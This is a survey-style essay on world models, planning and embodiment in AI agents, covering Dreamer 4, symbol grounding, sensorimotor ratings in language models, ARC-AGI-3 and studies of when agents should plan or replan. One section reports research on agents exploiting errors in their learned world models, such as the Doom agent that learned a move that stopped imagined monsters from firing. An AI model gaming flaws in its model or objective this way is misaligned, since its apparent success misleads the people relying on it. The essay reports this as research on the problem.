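*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. This requires gathering wood, making tools and finding iron in a randomly generated world. DreamerV3 built its model while playing, and every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million game steps.

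A robot that learned this way could break many things before it became competent. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play the real game, using only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft with mouse and keyboard. The program first learned to predict the next frames of the recordings, then to imitate the players and recognise when they had completed a task, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it played inside its own predictions and adjusted its policy to complete more tasks.

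Hafner and colleagues then ran Dreamer 4 in the game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, but found diamonds in only 0.7 per cent. A vision-language model trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Dreamer 4 also performed better than it had before practising in imagination, with the largest gains on the hardest items. As with V-JEPA 2, people had supplied the outline of the plan, in this case a fixed series of tasks leading towards diamonds.

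The model needed surprisingly few action records. When Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but only 100 hours of mouse and keyboard records, its accuracy improved at least 85 per cent as much as it did with the full records. It also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in parts of the game for which it had video but no action records.

### Planners that exploit their models' mistakes

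*World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, contains the best-known example of how training a policy inside a learned model can go wrong. Their agent had to dodge fireballs in a simple version of the video game Doom. Inside the model, it found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, but the monsters in the actual game still fired. When the model was set to be nearly deterministic, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model and 193 in the game, slightly worse than the 210 it would have averaged by moving at random.

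Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game more random so that the agent couldn't rely on any particular flaw in it. At the best setting, the agent survived for 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one. Too much randomness made the imagined game so hard that the agent learned less.

An ordinary search can run into the same problem without discovering any clever trick. Suppose every plan has a true cost of 5, and the model's estimates have random, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner compares 10 plans, the best will appear to cost about 3.5 on average. If it compares 1,000, the best will appear to cost about 1.8, although its true cost is still 5. A more thorough search tends to find larger underestimates, so it can make an inaccurate model more misleading.

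Current systems mostly deal with this by keeping plans close to the model's training data. V-JEPA 2 searches only movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in its training data. Dreamer 4 keeps a frozen copy of the policy that imitated people, and penalises the policy it trains in imagination for behaving differently from that copy. The penalty also makes it harder to discover strategies that no player in the recordings used, and discovering them is one of the main reasons for practising in imagination.

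Hafner and colleagues trained the policy on clips in which players completed a task, but trained the model's predictions only on clips chosen without regard to success. This was a further precaution, because a model that had mostly seen successful attempts might predict that any attempt would succeed.

Errors also build up when a model makes predictions from its own earlier predictions. Zholus and colleagues first trained RoboJEPA to predict two steps this way, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones on the obstacle task. When they extended the final stage of training to ten steps and used sharper images, performance rose much more steadily with compute. Replanning after each action also helps, as it did with the trolley, but it can correct an error only after the first action has had its effect. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that a glass will survive a knock, the next observation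 corrects the model's state only after the glass has broken.

### Agreement and disagreement with cognition-first designs

Besides valuing imagination, LeCun and ACE's designers both want one part of the system to set up the others for the task, and both put the system's basic values where its lower parts can't rewrite them. These values are a constitution written in English in ACE and a fixed formula for calculating the system's discomfort in LeCun's design.

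ACE takes its knowledge of the world from a language model, whereas LeCun thinks text leaves out too much of the physical world. ACE is also supposed to confine contact with the world to its lowest layer, while in model predictive control every round of planning starts from a new observation.

ACE's plans are roadmaps that people can read, while a JEPA's plan is a series of lists of numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained separate networks to turn these lists back into pictures, which give a rough idea of what the planner predicts.

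ACE's designers criticize LeCun's approach for tying reasoning to one body. RoboJEPA weakens this objection because one network learned from 12 types of robot, with only small parts of the network specific to each type. But the real-world tests used a type of arm it had trained on, so they don't show that its knowledge would transfer to an unfamiliar robot.

The two approaches may also be easier to combine than their advocates suggest. For both V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4, people had to break a long task into stages, the kind of work ACE gives to a language model. Zhang and colleagues propose linking the upper levels of H-JEPA to language, so that a person could state a goal in words and the lower levels would still plan with what they had learned from video and movement.

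## Whether planning and imagination can be learned without a body

If a language model set the goals for H-JEPA's upper levels, as Zhang and colleagues propose, it would rely on what it had learned about kitchens from text. ACE's designers think learning from text is enough for imagination and planning, while Brooks and LeCun think it leaves out too much. The dispute mixes at least three claims: that a system needs a body for its words to mean anything, that it needs one to acquire physical skills such as carrying a full glass, and that it needs one to learn to plan at all. A system might need a body to learn to carry the glass but still be able to plan a train journey without one.

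### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people who read them. *I, Large Language Model* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, retells his main example, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad thought a person who already spoke another language might eventually work out the meanings, but a person with no first language would keep looking up characters forever without learning what any of them meant.

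Harnad's solution requires a system to ground only some of its words. The system learns from its senses to recognise a few basic categories, such as horses and striped things, and attaches a name to each. It can then learn further categories from descriptions. For example, a system that can recognise horses and stripes can recognise the first zebra it sees if it has been told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. A system can therefore learn a great deal from language, provided that the definitions ultimately rest on categories it learned through its senses.

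A model trained only on text never connects words to anything but other words. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* explains that such a model represents a word by numbers that reflect which other words occur near it or in similar contexts, which is quite close to Harnad's dictionary, where symbols are defined only by other symbols.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this into an argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the speaker's communicative intent, which concerns something outside language, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding e means working out i, and they argue that a system that has only received expressions has nothing to learn the pairing from.

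They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how each person will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other person says that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out a useful answer.

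Current language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They have trained on far more text than two islanders could write, including a lot about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that they predicted failure only on a "sufficiently sensitive test". This makes the prediction hard to refute, because however many tests a model passes, a more sensitive one may remain.

They also limited the argument to systems trained on form alone, and allowed that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with other data, such as images. A coding agent that reads the error message from its own command is in contact with something outside the text, although it has no body. So even if the octopus argument is sound, it supports only a need for contact with the world, which is a weaker requirement than having a body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* makes a similar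 distinction for people, whose concepts may be grounded partly in their situation and in regularities of the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity.

Harnad has since discussed the problem with ChatGPT itself. In *Language writ large*, he maintains that language models have no sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that their coherence may come from constraints built into human language that show up at very large scale. If he is right, a model could produce good plans in words that mean nothing to it, and people could judge whether the plans will work without settling the question of meaning.

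### Chalmers's pure thinker

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the requirement for sensing altogether. In a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, LeCun argued that language models need sensory grounding to think and understand, and Chalmers disagreed. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) examines the thesis that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. Chalmers defines sensing broadly, to include input from outside, sensory experience, image-like representation and the body's sense of its own position. This makes the requirement easier to meet and the thesis therefore harder to refute.

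To refute the claim that thought requires the senses, Chalmers needs to show only that a *pure thinker* is possible, meaning a being that thinks but has never sensed anything and can't form mental images. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a man created in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he couldn't feel them, who would still be aware that he existed. Chalmers's example is an AI system without inputs or outputs that thinks about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description seems contradictory, and he argues that we should accept such a being as possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't.

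Chalmers considers several reasons why thought might require sensing or acting, and treats the two separately. The argument for sensing is that concepts consist partly of sensory representations, which is plausible for the concept *red* but much less so for *two*. The argument for acting is that thought consists partly of bodily movement. Proving a theorem may well involve *mental* action, such as moving from one step to the next, but Chalmers sees no reason why it should require the ability to move a limb. In each case, he accepts that some thought depends on the senses, the body or action, but denies that all thought does.

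A pure thinker could reason about logic, mathematics, causes and its own thoughts, but it couldn't fully grasp *red* or *loud*, or understand how to ride a bicycle. It would know space only as a mathematical structure. If it also received text, it could learn about Barack Obama or water, because its words would connect to those things through the people who used them, much as we know about people we have only read about. It would still have only a partial understanding of colours and bodily movements.

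The argument is more convincing about meaning than about learning. Chalmers thinks a human born without working senses would very probably never develop the ability to think. He also doesn't claim that language models think, only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent them from thinking. A pure thinker could plan as STRIPS did, by proving formulas, but a household robot deals mainly with the subjects Chalmers thinks such a thinker would understand least.

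### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, suggests settling the question by experiment. If models that learn from text alone have the same concepts as models with sensory input, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the tasks in question.

The largest comparison of this kind is by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They gave four language models the same questions that psychologists had put to thousands of people about some 4,442 words. Some questions concerned general qualities, such as how exciting or easy to imagine a word's meaning is. Others asked how far people experience the thing through each of six senses, or through actions of five parts of the body. The group then checked whether a model agreed with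 individual people as well as people agreed with one another:

| Type of question | Qualities rated | Matches to human level, all four models | Matches by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 7 | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 5 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

On average, the models did worst on movement. But GPT-4 produced every match on the senses and movement, so there was a large difference between models that the average doesn't show.

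GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, GPT-3.5's ratings of how visual things are correlated with people's at 0.27 and GPT-4's at 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the published version, GPT-4 improved most on GPT-3.5 for qualities closely related to vision. How closely a quality related to vision explained about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Xu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the images, because the models differed in many other ways that the companies hadn't disclosed. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), however, models with vision, including GPT-4o, did no better than text-only models on the visual ratings.

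The weak results on movement have two possible explanations. The training text may lack the information because people rarely write down which muscles they use, or knowledge of movement may have to come from moving. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found evidence for the first explanation. They gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's ratings of 2,358 words. On a test set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's overall pattern of similarities and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on movement in English, from 0.11 to 0.35.

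The model got this information from people with bodies, without needing a body itself. But its learning may have been fairly superficial. When Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about the same kind of knowledge, its ratings hardly improved. A model that had really learned what things feel like should have been able to use that knowledge both to answer questions and to give ratings.

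Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, each model listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 words, and the researchers sorted the answers into sensorimotor content, emotions and inner states, social content, and verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did. Across the words, their answers correlated with people's at 0.37 at most, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

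When Chlapanis and colleagues asked models directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The newer models therefore contain much of the information but, unlike people, don't produce it unprompted. A model used as a planner might answer correctly that a pan handle gets hot, yet write a plan that has the robot grab it, because the instruction didn't prompt it to account for heat.

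That is speculation, because none of these experiments involved planning. Ratings are also imprecise. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that people associate a fish market or a flea market with much stronger sensations than a stock market, so a rating of the word "market" alone depends on which one the rater has in mind. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise a deeper problem in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*. Language already encodes a lot of sensory experience, and if it encodes enough, learning from text becomes hard to distinguish from learning from the senses.

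### Watching compared with moving

Held and Hein's kitten experiment is the classic evidence that an animal has to act as well as sense. Some kittens walked and others rode in a carriage, so only the walkers controlled what they saw. The riders later failed even to reach out a paw as a surface approached.

The 1963 experiment tested a physical skill, whether the kittens could guide their movements by sight. It is weak evidence about whether an animal could work out a route in its head. The deficit also disappeared after the passive kittens had moved freely in a lit room for two days.

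Machines can also learn from movements they didn't make. V-JEPA 2 learned to control a robot arm from recordings of people operating one, without choosing any movements itself during training. A kitten can't receive a record of another kitten's movements and their results. V-JEPA 2 still needed records of action, however, which supports part of Held and Hein's conclusion, namely that a system that controls a body has to learn how movement changes what it senses.

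Watching may be enough to learn to predict how objects behave on their own. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta showed models pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Models that had learned to predict video in a latent representation, as V-JEPA does, made larger prediction errors on the impossible clips. Even models trained on a single week of video scored above chance. Language models with vision scored close to chance on the same tests. Those language models are now well out of date, so the study is better evidence that models can learn this from video than that language models can't learn it.

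Chalmers finds surprisingly little evidence that training on images improves a model's reasoning in text. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without vision on law school entrance tests and other exams, and the two versions usually got similar scores. He also cites work by Pavlick and others in which models trained on text about colours or directions arranged them in almost the same pattern as models trained on images. Chalmers argues that a powerful enough model should do equally well on text tasks whether it gets the same information as pictures or as words.

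His condition that the information is the same matters a great deal. Nobody writes down how hard each finger presses on a wet glass and, as Brooks objected, video doesn't record it either. If text and video fail to teach dexterity because they lack this information, recorded touch readings would help more than a body with no touch sensors.

Knowledge from text and images helps robots, and developers of vision-language-action models start from networks that already have it. Chalmers notes that adapting a language model's representations for embodied action takes only brief training. There is less evidence that bodily experience improves thought. Robot training made Physical Intelligence's model worse at following instructions, but the data was too narrow for this to be a fair test.

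### Planning in an unfamiliar environment

The claim that planning in general needs a body is the strongest of the three. Brooks's *physical grounding hypothesis*, which Müller quotes, is that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world. His argument from evolution also implies that reasoning comes after moving. Serov (2022) goes further in *Kernel Based Cognitive Architecture for Autonomous Agents*. He proposes starting an agent with reflexes and letting its symbols develop from there, and he calls the study of mental development from the sensorimotor stage onwards the only route to truly autonomous general AI. He reports no experiments comparing this route with others.

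ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of the claim because a system can't pass it by recalling plans from text. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to act to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness it uses to compare models.

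Astra has no body, so its results show that a system can explore an unfamiliar environment, work out its rules and plan in it without one. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the material available to it at each step. For these games at least, most of Astra's shortfall on the standard harness came from how information was handled, and software could correct that.

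The score is weaker evidence that planning can be *learned* without a body. Astra learned from text by people who had bodies, and their writing is full of plans they had tried in the physical world. Serov could say that Astra inherited the results of a sensorimotor stage that other minds had gone through. But that would be a much weaker claim than his original one, because it would allow a designer to skip the stage.

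ARC-AGI-3 also does not support the idea that a system can do without the loop. Each move changes what the system observes next, and the system learns the rules from those changes. In Brooks's terms, Astra is situated in the game but not embodied. OpenAI also trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives rewards, so Astra had practiced learning from the results of its actions before the test.

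Success in the games is very weak evidence of physical skill. A model that makes a wrong move loses a turn, and the game pauses while the model computes its next move. A robot carrying a full glass has to keep correcting its grip as the water moves, and the information it needs about the glass may not be in any text.

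## What separate planning does to performance

A software agent can usually stop to think, unlike a robot carrying a full glass. A separate planner may still harm its performance, because a bad plan leads the part that carries it out to take the wrong actions. The best evidence on what planning contributes comes from experiments that run nearly the same system with and without it. Most of these experiments used software agents and games, which are cheaper than robots, and language models that newer ones have since surpassed.

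### A planner and an executor on the web

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) split a web agent into two language models. The planner turns a request into steps written in words. For example, if the request is to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the steps are to open the list of contributors, then find the top one and follow them. The executor reads the web page's code and turns each step into clicks and typing. They argue for the split because a single model tends to drift from its goal when it has to both keep track of the strategy and choose every click.

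The test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on sites that include a shop, a forum and a map. Both models were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In every row below, the executor had trained on the same 1,113 benchmark examples and 923 synthetic ones, and each row from the third onwards adds something to the planner in the row above:

| Planner | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.0 |
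| Untrained | 23.6 |
| Trained on the benchmark's examples | 20.6 |
| Plus plans from the synthetic examples | 30.3 |
| Plus 10,000 synthetic plans | 39.4 |
| Plus 5,000 plans aimed at earlier failures | 43.6 |
| Plus a new plan after every action | 53.9 |
| Plus written reasoning in both models | 57.6 |

With an untrained planner, the agent did much worse than the executor alone, because the planner lacked information about how these particular sites worked and produced confusing plans. The planner helped only after it was trained on thousands of extra plans. The agent then completed 72 tasks (43.6 per cent), compared with 61 without the planner, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

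The split also has an advantage in this comparison, because the single model never received the 15,000 synthetic plans. Erdogan and colleagues point out that nearly doubling the single model's training examples had added only 0.6 percentage points. That suggests more recorded actions wouldn't have closed the gap, but the single model might have gained from learning to write plans itself. Another single model, WebRL, used reinforcement learning to reach 49.1 per cent on the same benchmark, beating every version of the split that kept to its original plan.

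A good planner greatly helped a weak executor. With an executor that had no web training, the success rate rose from 9.9 per cent without a planner to 44.2 per cent with the planner that replanned after every action. Some of this gain came from knowledge of the sites, which reached the executor through the plan.

Replanning after every action raised the trained executor's score by 10.3 points. The original plan often had to be vague because some details, such as the name of the top contributor, were unknown until the agent opened the page that listed contributors. A planner that sees the page can put the name into the next version of the plan, which then also serves as the agent's memory. Separating planning from action therefore worked best when the two were least separated in time, but this version was slow because the planner had to run before every click.

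Two models that look at the same screen may also disagree about what is on it. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a procedure for this case, in which both models receive a list of the points where they differ and must re-examine the screen, with neither reading presumed correct. A single model can misread a screen too, but it doesn't need a procedure for resolving disagreements between models.

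### How often to replan

Replanning at every step isn't always best. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3 on two games without training it for either. In Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft, the agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. In the other game, it searches a network of points but sees only those nearby. The group ran 100 random versions of each game and varied how often the agent planned. In both games, agents that planned at intermediate intervals did better than those that planned at every step or never. The general pattern was the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a text adventure.

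In the network search, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often because it kept changing its plan. Agents that never planned also doubled back a lot, because they had no plan to follow.

Paglieri and colleagues describe the choice as a comparison of costs and benefits. A new plan is worth making if it improves the expected reward by more than it costs in tokens, delay and instability. Delay costs nothing in these games, which pause while the agent thinks. They model the cost of instability as

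instability = k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k sets how much harm indecision does. If Q is 0.5, an agent that replans at every step pays ten times as much as one that replans at every tenth. If every plan is perfect, Q is 1 and neither pays anything. The formula is only a way of thinking about the problem, since the group never measured k or Q.

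It does suggest why Erdogan and colleagues found such a large gain from constant replanning. Their planner had trained on examples of replanning, so its plans were probably better than those of an untrained Llama. Web pages also keep revealing things the planner couldn't have known. Erdogan and colleagues compared only a fixed plan with a new plan after every action, so replanning every few actions might have done better still.

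The right interval also depends on the kind of plan. A general plan, such as controlling the centre in chess, stays useful for many moves but gives little guidance on any single move. A detailed list of moves gives clear guidance until the opponent does something unexpected.

A model told to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, to decide when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 games played by the larger model, and then learned by reinforcement in Crafter, with a penalty for every token it used on plans. It scored 0.387, against 0.379 for the untrained larger model, and wrote 85 per cent fewer tokens. When the group skipped the imitation stage, the agent that could plan did worse than one that couldn't.

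Even the fully trained agent completed only about 20 per cent of its plans, as judged by a language model. When a person wrote the plans instead, the agent collected diamonds, which it had never done on its own, so it could evidently carry out better plans than it could make.

### Thinking longer or looking again

An agent that is unsure what to do can reason further from the information it has or act to get more. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 62 tasks from the full WebArena benchmark, using Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The agent completed 14.8 per cent of the tasks when it only output actions and 23.8 per cent when it reasoned in writing before each one.

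The group then gave the reasoning agent more computation in three ways. Making it "wait and think again" before acting raised its success rate to about 26 per cent, where it levelled off. Sampling up to seven candidate actions at each step and taking a vote used the most computation and helped the least. The third method prompted the agent to reconsider when it signalled that it had finished, so that it could continue acting. This raised its success rate to at least 28 per cent.

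With 62 tasks, the difference between 26 and 28 per cent is about one task. The request to reconsider is also a request to think, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate thinking from acting. The agent's use of the extra computation is more informative. After a request to reconsider, it changed its decision about 25 per cent of the time. In one case it noticed that it had found the right address in an address book when the task was to change that address. Extra thought before an action changed the action only 15 per cent of the time, and mostly reordered the same subtasks. With too many requests to reconsider, the agent began to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

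Shen and colleagues got clearer results by training the agent. They limited it to 10 actions per task at first and raised the limit to 30 as it learned. Training raised its success rate from 55.8 to 64.8 per cent on 427 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites. An agent trained with a limit of 10 throughout reached 59.1 per cent, while one that started with a limit of 30 fell to 45.2 per cent because it learned to browse aimlessly. As the agent with the rising limit came to use more actions, it wrote less before each one.

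Acting more also had drawbacks. On GitHub tasks, the trained agent did worse than the untrained one (45.2 against 54.8 per cent), partly because it searched the web when the site's own filters would have been enough. In one task that asked for a project from 2022, it noted that a project dated from 2021 and submitted it anyway. Shen and colleagues think more careful reasoning at each step might prevent such mistakes.

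Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied agents that reason when they should be consulting their environment. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and had a language model rate almost 4,000 runs from 0 to 10 for what they call overthinking. A run scored high if the agent planned at length but did little, issued several commands without waiting to see whether the first had worked, or gave up because it predicted failure. They didn't tell the rating model which runs had fixed the bug.

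Models trained to reason at length had an average rating of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Models with higher ratings fixed fewer bugs, but this is only a correlation, and a hard bug could cause both a long, fruitless plan and a failure.

The name "overthinking" is also a little misleading, because OpenAI's o1 got a worse rating for it at low reasoning effort than at high. The model fixed 29.1 per cent of the bugs at high effort and 21.0 per cent at low, but the whole test cost $1,400 at high effort and $400 at low. Cuadron and colleagues got a similar result for $800 by running the low setting twice on each bug and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking rating, which fixed 27.3 per cent. The ratings are therefore useful for choosing between attempts, whether or not overthinking causes the failures.

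Changing the harness mattered more than any of this. At the same high effort, o1 fixed 47.7 per cent of the bugs when it requested its tools through OpenAI's built-in format for function calls instead of writing the requests as ordinary text. That gain of 18.6 points is more than twice the gain from extra reasoning. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains all of it, because the same change raised o1's score on a separate test of function calls only from 36 to 41 per cent. But a difference this large, like the one between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, makes it risky to compare a planner in one study with an agent without one in another.

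All of these agents could act, look at the result and try again. A wrong click can usually be fixed with another click, and a programmer can rerun a failed test any number of times. An agent about to send a payment has much more reason to think first, because trying the action is not a safe way to learn what it does. Benchmarks rarely measure this kind of foresight, since they mostly record whether the agent finished the task. Of 64 benchmarks for software and robot agents that Chen and colleagues examined, only five explicitly test whether a system can predict the effects of its actions.

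The tasks are also short, with most WebArena tasks taking around six steps, while a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls. Shen and colleagues found that practice with longer runs helped most on a complicated content-management site and made little difference on the forum. Separate planning may help more on tasks that last for days, but these experiments can't confirm it.

### When the world doesn't wait

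Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that continue whether or not the agent has finished thinking. The agent has to cross lanes of traffic in one, guide a growing snake to food that soon disappears in another, and cook alongside a partner in the third. The game advances one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens, and if the agent hasn't chosen a move by then, the game applies a default.

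The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose a move at every step. The planner used DeepSeek R1, which reasoned for as long as it needed and then issued a series of moves. A third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. V3 chose every move after reading whatever R1 had written so far.

Wen and colleagues ran each agent 32 times per setting and scaled the scores from 0 to 1. As the time per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planner fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker from 0.90 to 0.58, while the reactive agent's score held steady. As the games got harder, the reactive agent fell from 0.89 to 0.15 and AgileThinker from 0.88 to 0.50.

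One snake game shows both weaknesses. The nearest food was in a spot the snake couldn't escape from. The reactive agent went for it and died three moves later. The planner spotted the trap, but its plan was based on the snake's position two steps earlier and ran the snake into a wall. In AgileThinker, the fast model used the snake's current position and the slow model's warning about the food to steer towards a safer target.

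AgileThinker ran two models at the same time, so some of its advantage may come from extra computing. Still, stopping the planner early was no substitute for the two-model design. R1 scored 0.01 when it was cut off at the time limit, compared with 0.39 for V3.

In a check with a real clock, the games advanced once every six minutes, about as long as DeepSeek's service took to generate 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker scored 0.88 at crossing the road, compared with 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planner. In the snake game, the two best agents were much closer, at 0.45 and 0.37. These results are best read as showing how the trade-off works, because six minutes per step is far too slow for current robots.

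Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, allowed far less time, between 50 and 400 tokens per step. They trained a small model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, to play Snake and Frogger. A model trained on games that waited for it lost at least 97 per cent of its reward at the fastest setting, because it had learned to reason for longer than the moving game allowed.

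They then changed the training in three stages. They let the game move on while the model was thinking, inserted each new view of the game into its unfinished reasoning, and began with a slow game that gradually sped up. The scores below are for Snake, on types of task that the model had practised:

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
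| Game moves on | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Plus new views during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Plus gradual speeding up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Another version, trained to output moves without reasoning, was unaffected by the game's speed but scored poorly. The models that had learned to reason in a moving game equalled or beat it at every speed, and the fully trained one beat it by an average of 33 per cent on familiar types of task. Even fifty tokens of reasoning, or a few short sentences, improved play.

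A single network did both the thinking and the acting, without a separate planner, and it did best when fresh observations interrupted its thoughts. This is some evidence against the cognition-first idea that reasoning works better at a distance from momentary input, at least in games where a car can arrive while the model is still thinking. The experiments don't test decisions that last for months, which ACE's strategy layers are meant to handle.

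The two studies got different results with AgileThinker. In the tests by Schneider and colleagues, it earned an average of 18 per cent of the reward on unfamiliar tasks, no better than the model trained on a game that waits for each move. They built it from that model, so its fast half had no training under time pressure. It was also far smaller than DeepSeek's models and had at most a tenth of the shortest time that Wen and colleagues allowed. A slow planner running alongside a fast one can help only if it produces something useful before the situation changes, which it probably can't do in 50 tokens.

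### Written reasoning in robots

Robots face the same trade-off but have less time to decide. *Embodied chain-of-thought*, a method from 2024, has a vision-language-action model write out its reasoning before the robot moves. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and its reasoning takes 100 tokens, the robot waits two seconds for each decision.

How much of that delay is necessary depends on why writing out the reasoning helps. If the robot works something out as it writes, it has to keep writing and accept the delay. If the benefit comes mainly from training on written reasoning, which gives the network better internal features, the robot could learn from the reasoning and then leave it out when it moves. LeCun's proposal that planning should turn into habit relies on something like the second possibility.

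The Crafter experiments offer some evidence on this, though only from a game. Paglieri and colleagues trained two copies of the small Llama on the same sequences of actions, but included the larger model's plans for only one. The copy that saw the plans progressed further in the game and stayed closer to the original model, so it probably forgot less. The researchers suggest that a plan makes the actions that follow easier to learn because it explains them. When they also trained the model to predict, in text, what it would observe next, it played worse.

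That comparison doesn't separate the two explanations, because the copy that trained on plans also wrote plans while it played. A later test comes closer to separating them. When the group raised the penalty for planning during reinforcement learning, the agent wrote fewer and shorter plans, but its performance didn't fall much. The group takes this as a sign that the agent had absorbed some of the planning into its weights. However, Crafter pauses until the agent moves, and the agent gets a description of its surroundings in words. A robot has to judge distances from camera images, and it may need written reasoning about where things are more than the Crafter agent does.

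Dropping the written plan would also remove a way to steer the agent, a loss that success rates don't measure. A person could guide the Crafter agent to the diamonds only because it had learned to follow explicit plans, and Paglieri and colleagues argue that an agent that plans only in its weights can't be steered this way.

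## Goals the system sets for itself

In the planning experiments, the agents chose their own steps, but people gave them either a task or a score to raise. ACE's designers want a system that also decides what is worth doing.

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguishes two kinds of self-direction in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). A system with *executive autonomy* chooses the means to a goal that someone else gave it. A system with *motivational autonomy*, or goal autonomy, has goals of its own. In a commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), a collection edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin, he adds that autonomy is always autonomy from someone or something, in some respect. For example, a delivery drone may be autonomous from its operator in choosing its route but not in choosing its destination.

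According to Castelfranchi's *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), evolution or a designer can build a goal into a system, or the system can learn it, adopt it from someone else, or discover it by reasoning as a means to another goal. To adopt a goal is to want something because someone else wants it, as a shop assistant does when a customer asks for a larger size. The assistant has his own motives for helping and could refuse, so a system with its own goals needn't be selfish or disobedient. Jeeves, the household robot in the ACE paper, would adopt its owner's goals in the same way.

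Antonio Chella, a roboticist at the University of Palermo, argues in the same 2012 collection that real autonomy also requires a body, and that interacting with the world must change a system's internal structure. One of his examples is Ecobot, a robot that looks for insects and turns them into energy. By this standard, a language model with fixed weights isn't autonomous, whatever goals appear in its output. But Ecobot's need for fuel also came from its designers, and a program without a body could have a similar need for computing time.

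### Principles, drives and exploration

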